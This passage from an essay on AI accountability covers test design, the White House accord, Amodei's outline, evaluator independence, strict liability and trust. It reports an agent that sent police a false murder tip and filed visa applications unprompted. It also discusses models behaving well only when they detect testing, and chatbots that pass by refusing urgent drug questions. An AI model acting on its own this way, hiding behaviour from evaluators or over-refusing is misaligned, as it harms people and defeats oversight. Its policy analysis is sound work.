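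The measure needs a large enough test as well as a pass mark. If a faulty chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of these conversations, it would do so about 20 times in 2,000 on average, and has only about a 1% chance of staying within a limit of 10. With 200 conversations and a limit of one bad reply, the allowed failure rate is still 0.5%, but the chatbot would pass about 40% of the time.

If an outside verifier keeps the test questions secret, the company cannot train its chatbot to answer them. Otherwise, a good score might show only that the chatbot had learned the test.

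The publication rule covers every result because a company that could hide its failures could repeat the test until it passed. On the test with 200 conversations, the faulty chatbot would have almost an 80% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Publication also lets hospitals and users act on a bad result without waiting for a regulator.

The penalty makes the promise credible to people who distrust the company. Because the regulator already holds the money as a deposit, the company can't refuse to pay later. If the chance of detection is 90%, a $50 million penalty should deter the company from breaking its promise for any gain below $45 million. A large developer might gain more than that by releasing a popular update early, so the deposit should rise with revenue.

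Even a promise this detailed covers only one known problem, so the chatbot could pass and still encourage someone's delusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a broader approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish their assessments. A developer might claim, for example, that it monitors every internal use of its most capable model. Evaluators could disprove this by finding one unmonitored use, without predicting what the model might do there.

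### The White House accord and Amodei's outline

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight they agreed to:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
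- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three.

The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for these commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

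Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws instead. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit their models to outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and legislation would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

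The table compares all three with the elements of the rewritten promise.

| Element | September accord | December deadlines | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Set up four layers of oversight | Form a team, hire an auditor, plan controls | Assess risks, accept tests and evaluators, wait before using stronger models |
| Deadline | None | December 31 and January 31 | Tied to events, such as the start of training |
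| Measure | None | Unspecified "minimum internal standards" | "Unacceptable risk", not yet defined |
| Verifier | An independent auditor that the company hires | The same | Government agencies or organizations they license, plus embedded evaluators |
| Publication | No reported requirement | No reported requirement for auditors' findings | Disclosure of serious incidents, with sensitive details for evaluators or regulators |
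| Penalty | None | None | The government could block a release or training run |

The December dates are an improvement, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could hire one on December 31, show it very little and still meet the deadline. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on board oversight is looser still. In the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept the commitment.

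The lack of a publication rule may be the most serious gap. Auditors report to the board committee, so if they found warnings like those OpenAI's staff missed before the Hugging Face break-in, the public might never learn about them. The government has also been secretive about the voluntary framework that federal officials use to review frontier models, and outsiders can't tell whether companies comply with it without seeing its terms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

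Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, confirms that missing a deadline carries no penalty. The companies may still fear one, since Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, writes that the administration strongly implied it would restrict the release of products from companies that ignored its voluntary measures. In October, the administration went further and ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents of AI agents acting on their own and to help the organizations affected. The order followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its agents had tried to fill out US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic apparently discovered these incidents months after they happened, while searching old logs.

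An unwritten threat can change what companies do, but it is a poor substitute for a penalty set in advance. Nobody knows what would trigger it, and officials could enforce it less strictly against companies they like. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Even if the donation had no influence, it gives outsiders reason to doubt that officials would treat OpenAI the same as a company out of favor.

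Amodei's outline has a stronger verifier and a real penalty, but it isn't law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation that Congress passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. Any law would also need to define how much more capable a model must be before the waiting period applies, or companies would argue that each new model fell just short.

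Anthropic's June framework was more specific in some respects. According to The Decoder, it would require a risk report at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days. Developers would have six months after the rules took effect to hire an independent evaluator.

Anthropic has also begun following some of Amodei's principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, whereas Amodei suggests that the law might require 60 to 90 days. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps delay Anthropic's work, so they are some evidence of its commitment, but outsiders can't easily verify them. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because the public could be at risk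 if one company didn't comply.

### Who checks the developer

An evaluator adds little if the developer can influence its verdict. Financial ties are the most obvious concern, since an evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. Personal ties can have a similar effect. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for a leading developer, hope to do so or have friends there. Evaluators may also come to share the outlook of the developer's staff if they see them every day.

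Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has given a team from METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, access to its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work there on equipment Anthropic supplies. This makes them somewhat dependent on the company operationally, though it could hardly let sensitive information leave on laptops it doesn't own.

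*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Some redactions are necessary, because a detailed description of a security flaw could help attackers. To prevent abuse, a report should mark every redaction, and someone other than the developer should settle disputes about them.

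Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Even if it owns no Anthropic shares, it may have a lot to lose from a report that frightens customers away from AI or ends the partnership.

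The main reply to such objections is that independence is worth little without expertise. A model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, and an evaluator who has never trained a model may not notice. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A large investment could also make evaluators more independent in the long run if it helped them win many clients, because losing any one client would then matter less. Anthropic acknowledges that there is still no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they are allowed to see.

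A good funding system would keep evaluators' pay from depending on their findings. Developers could pay a fee into a common fund, and a regulator could use it to hire evaluators for fixed terms that a developer couldn't cut short. The regulator should also decide which evaluator reviews which developer. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault and each evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it. A company that could consult three evaluators separately and publish only the most favorable report would be caught only if all three found the fault, which would happen about 34% of the time (0.7³) if their chances were independent. Anthropic's June framework proposed a rating and assignment system to prevent this "evaluator shopping".

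Rules for personal ties would be harder to write, because banning everyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the best evaluators. A more practical rule would require evaluators to disclose past jobs and close relationships, stay off reviews of recent employers, and wait before joining a company they had assessed. Assigning two evaluation organizations to the same developer would also help, particularly if they hired from different places.

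Outside evaluators need access as much as independence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Risks can also depend on a company's procedures, such as how its staff respond to an alert. Evaluators therefore need to see training and internal use, read logs and question employees. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the events at OpenAI support it.

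Government employees could do the work instead. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It would be more independent of the companies, but an administration could pressure its inspectors to help a favored company or hurt another. Letting inspectors publish their findings without political approval would reduce that risk.

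### Strict liability

Another approach is to make developers pay for harm regardless of what they promised. Kahn explains that under strict liability, a company is responsible for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent and meant no harm. Many jurisdictions apply this rule to dangerous animals, so the owner of a tiger has to compensate anyone it injures, no matter how strong the cage was.

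In the medical advice case, an injured user would have to prove that the chatbot's advice caused the injury, but not that managers had overruled a test. The company would owe compensation whether it had been ignorant or reckless, so it would have less reason to hide what its managers knew, though it would still have reason to hide the harm.

Strict liability also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, which usually knows more about its models than a regulator does. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would cause $10 billion in harm from 2% to 1%. It reduces the company's expected liability by:

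0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The company should therefore buy the safeguard even if nobody checks on it, provided that it could pay for the harm and victims could usually trace their injuries to the model. A company with only $3 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it just $30 million, and it does better to take the risk. If a company could pay in full but courts held it responsible in only 40% of such accidents, it would expect to save $40 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

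Compulsory insurance could help with the first problem. An insurer that might have to pay billions would want to inspect the company's safeguards before setting a price, and would lose money if it accepted false assurances. However, insurers have little experience to help them estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and might refuse to cover one.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push developers to compete with their own customers. Developers might stop publishing model weights if the law made them pay for damage that strangers caused by misusing them. A developer liable for errors in a customer's medical app might prefer to build its own app, where it could control how people used the model.

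Liability also comes too late for some harms. Money can compensate a business for a hacked server but can't restore a life, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. So outside testing before release and liability afterwards complement each other.

### Restoring trust or deserving it

Governments often want the public to trust AI more. One good reason is that companies have less incentive to behave well if they expect to be distrusted whatever they do. But higher trust is a poor aim in itself, because a persuasive apology can raise it even if nothing else changes.

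The British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished between trust and trustworthiness in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that people should try to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. On this view, the main goals of AI policy are to make developers trustworthy and to give outsiders the evidence they need to recognize which ones are.

Suppose one developer passes 95% of its independent safety tests and another passes 60%, but 40% of the public trusts each of them. A publicity campaign that raised trust in both to 55% would help the worse developer as much as the better one. Publishing the test results might instead raise trust in the better developer to 55% and lower trust in the other to 25%. Average trust would still be 40%, but more people would trust the developer with the better safety results.

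O'Neill also warned that accountability can backfire if it relies on crude targets that distract people from doing their jobs well. The medicine test could have this effect if engineers made the chatbot refuse every question about drugs, including urgent ones about an overdose. The company would pass the test even though its users were less safe. Evaluators would have to check for useful answers as well as dangerous ones, and change the test when companies learned to pass it without improving.
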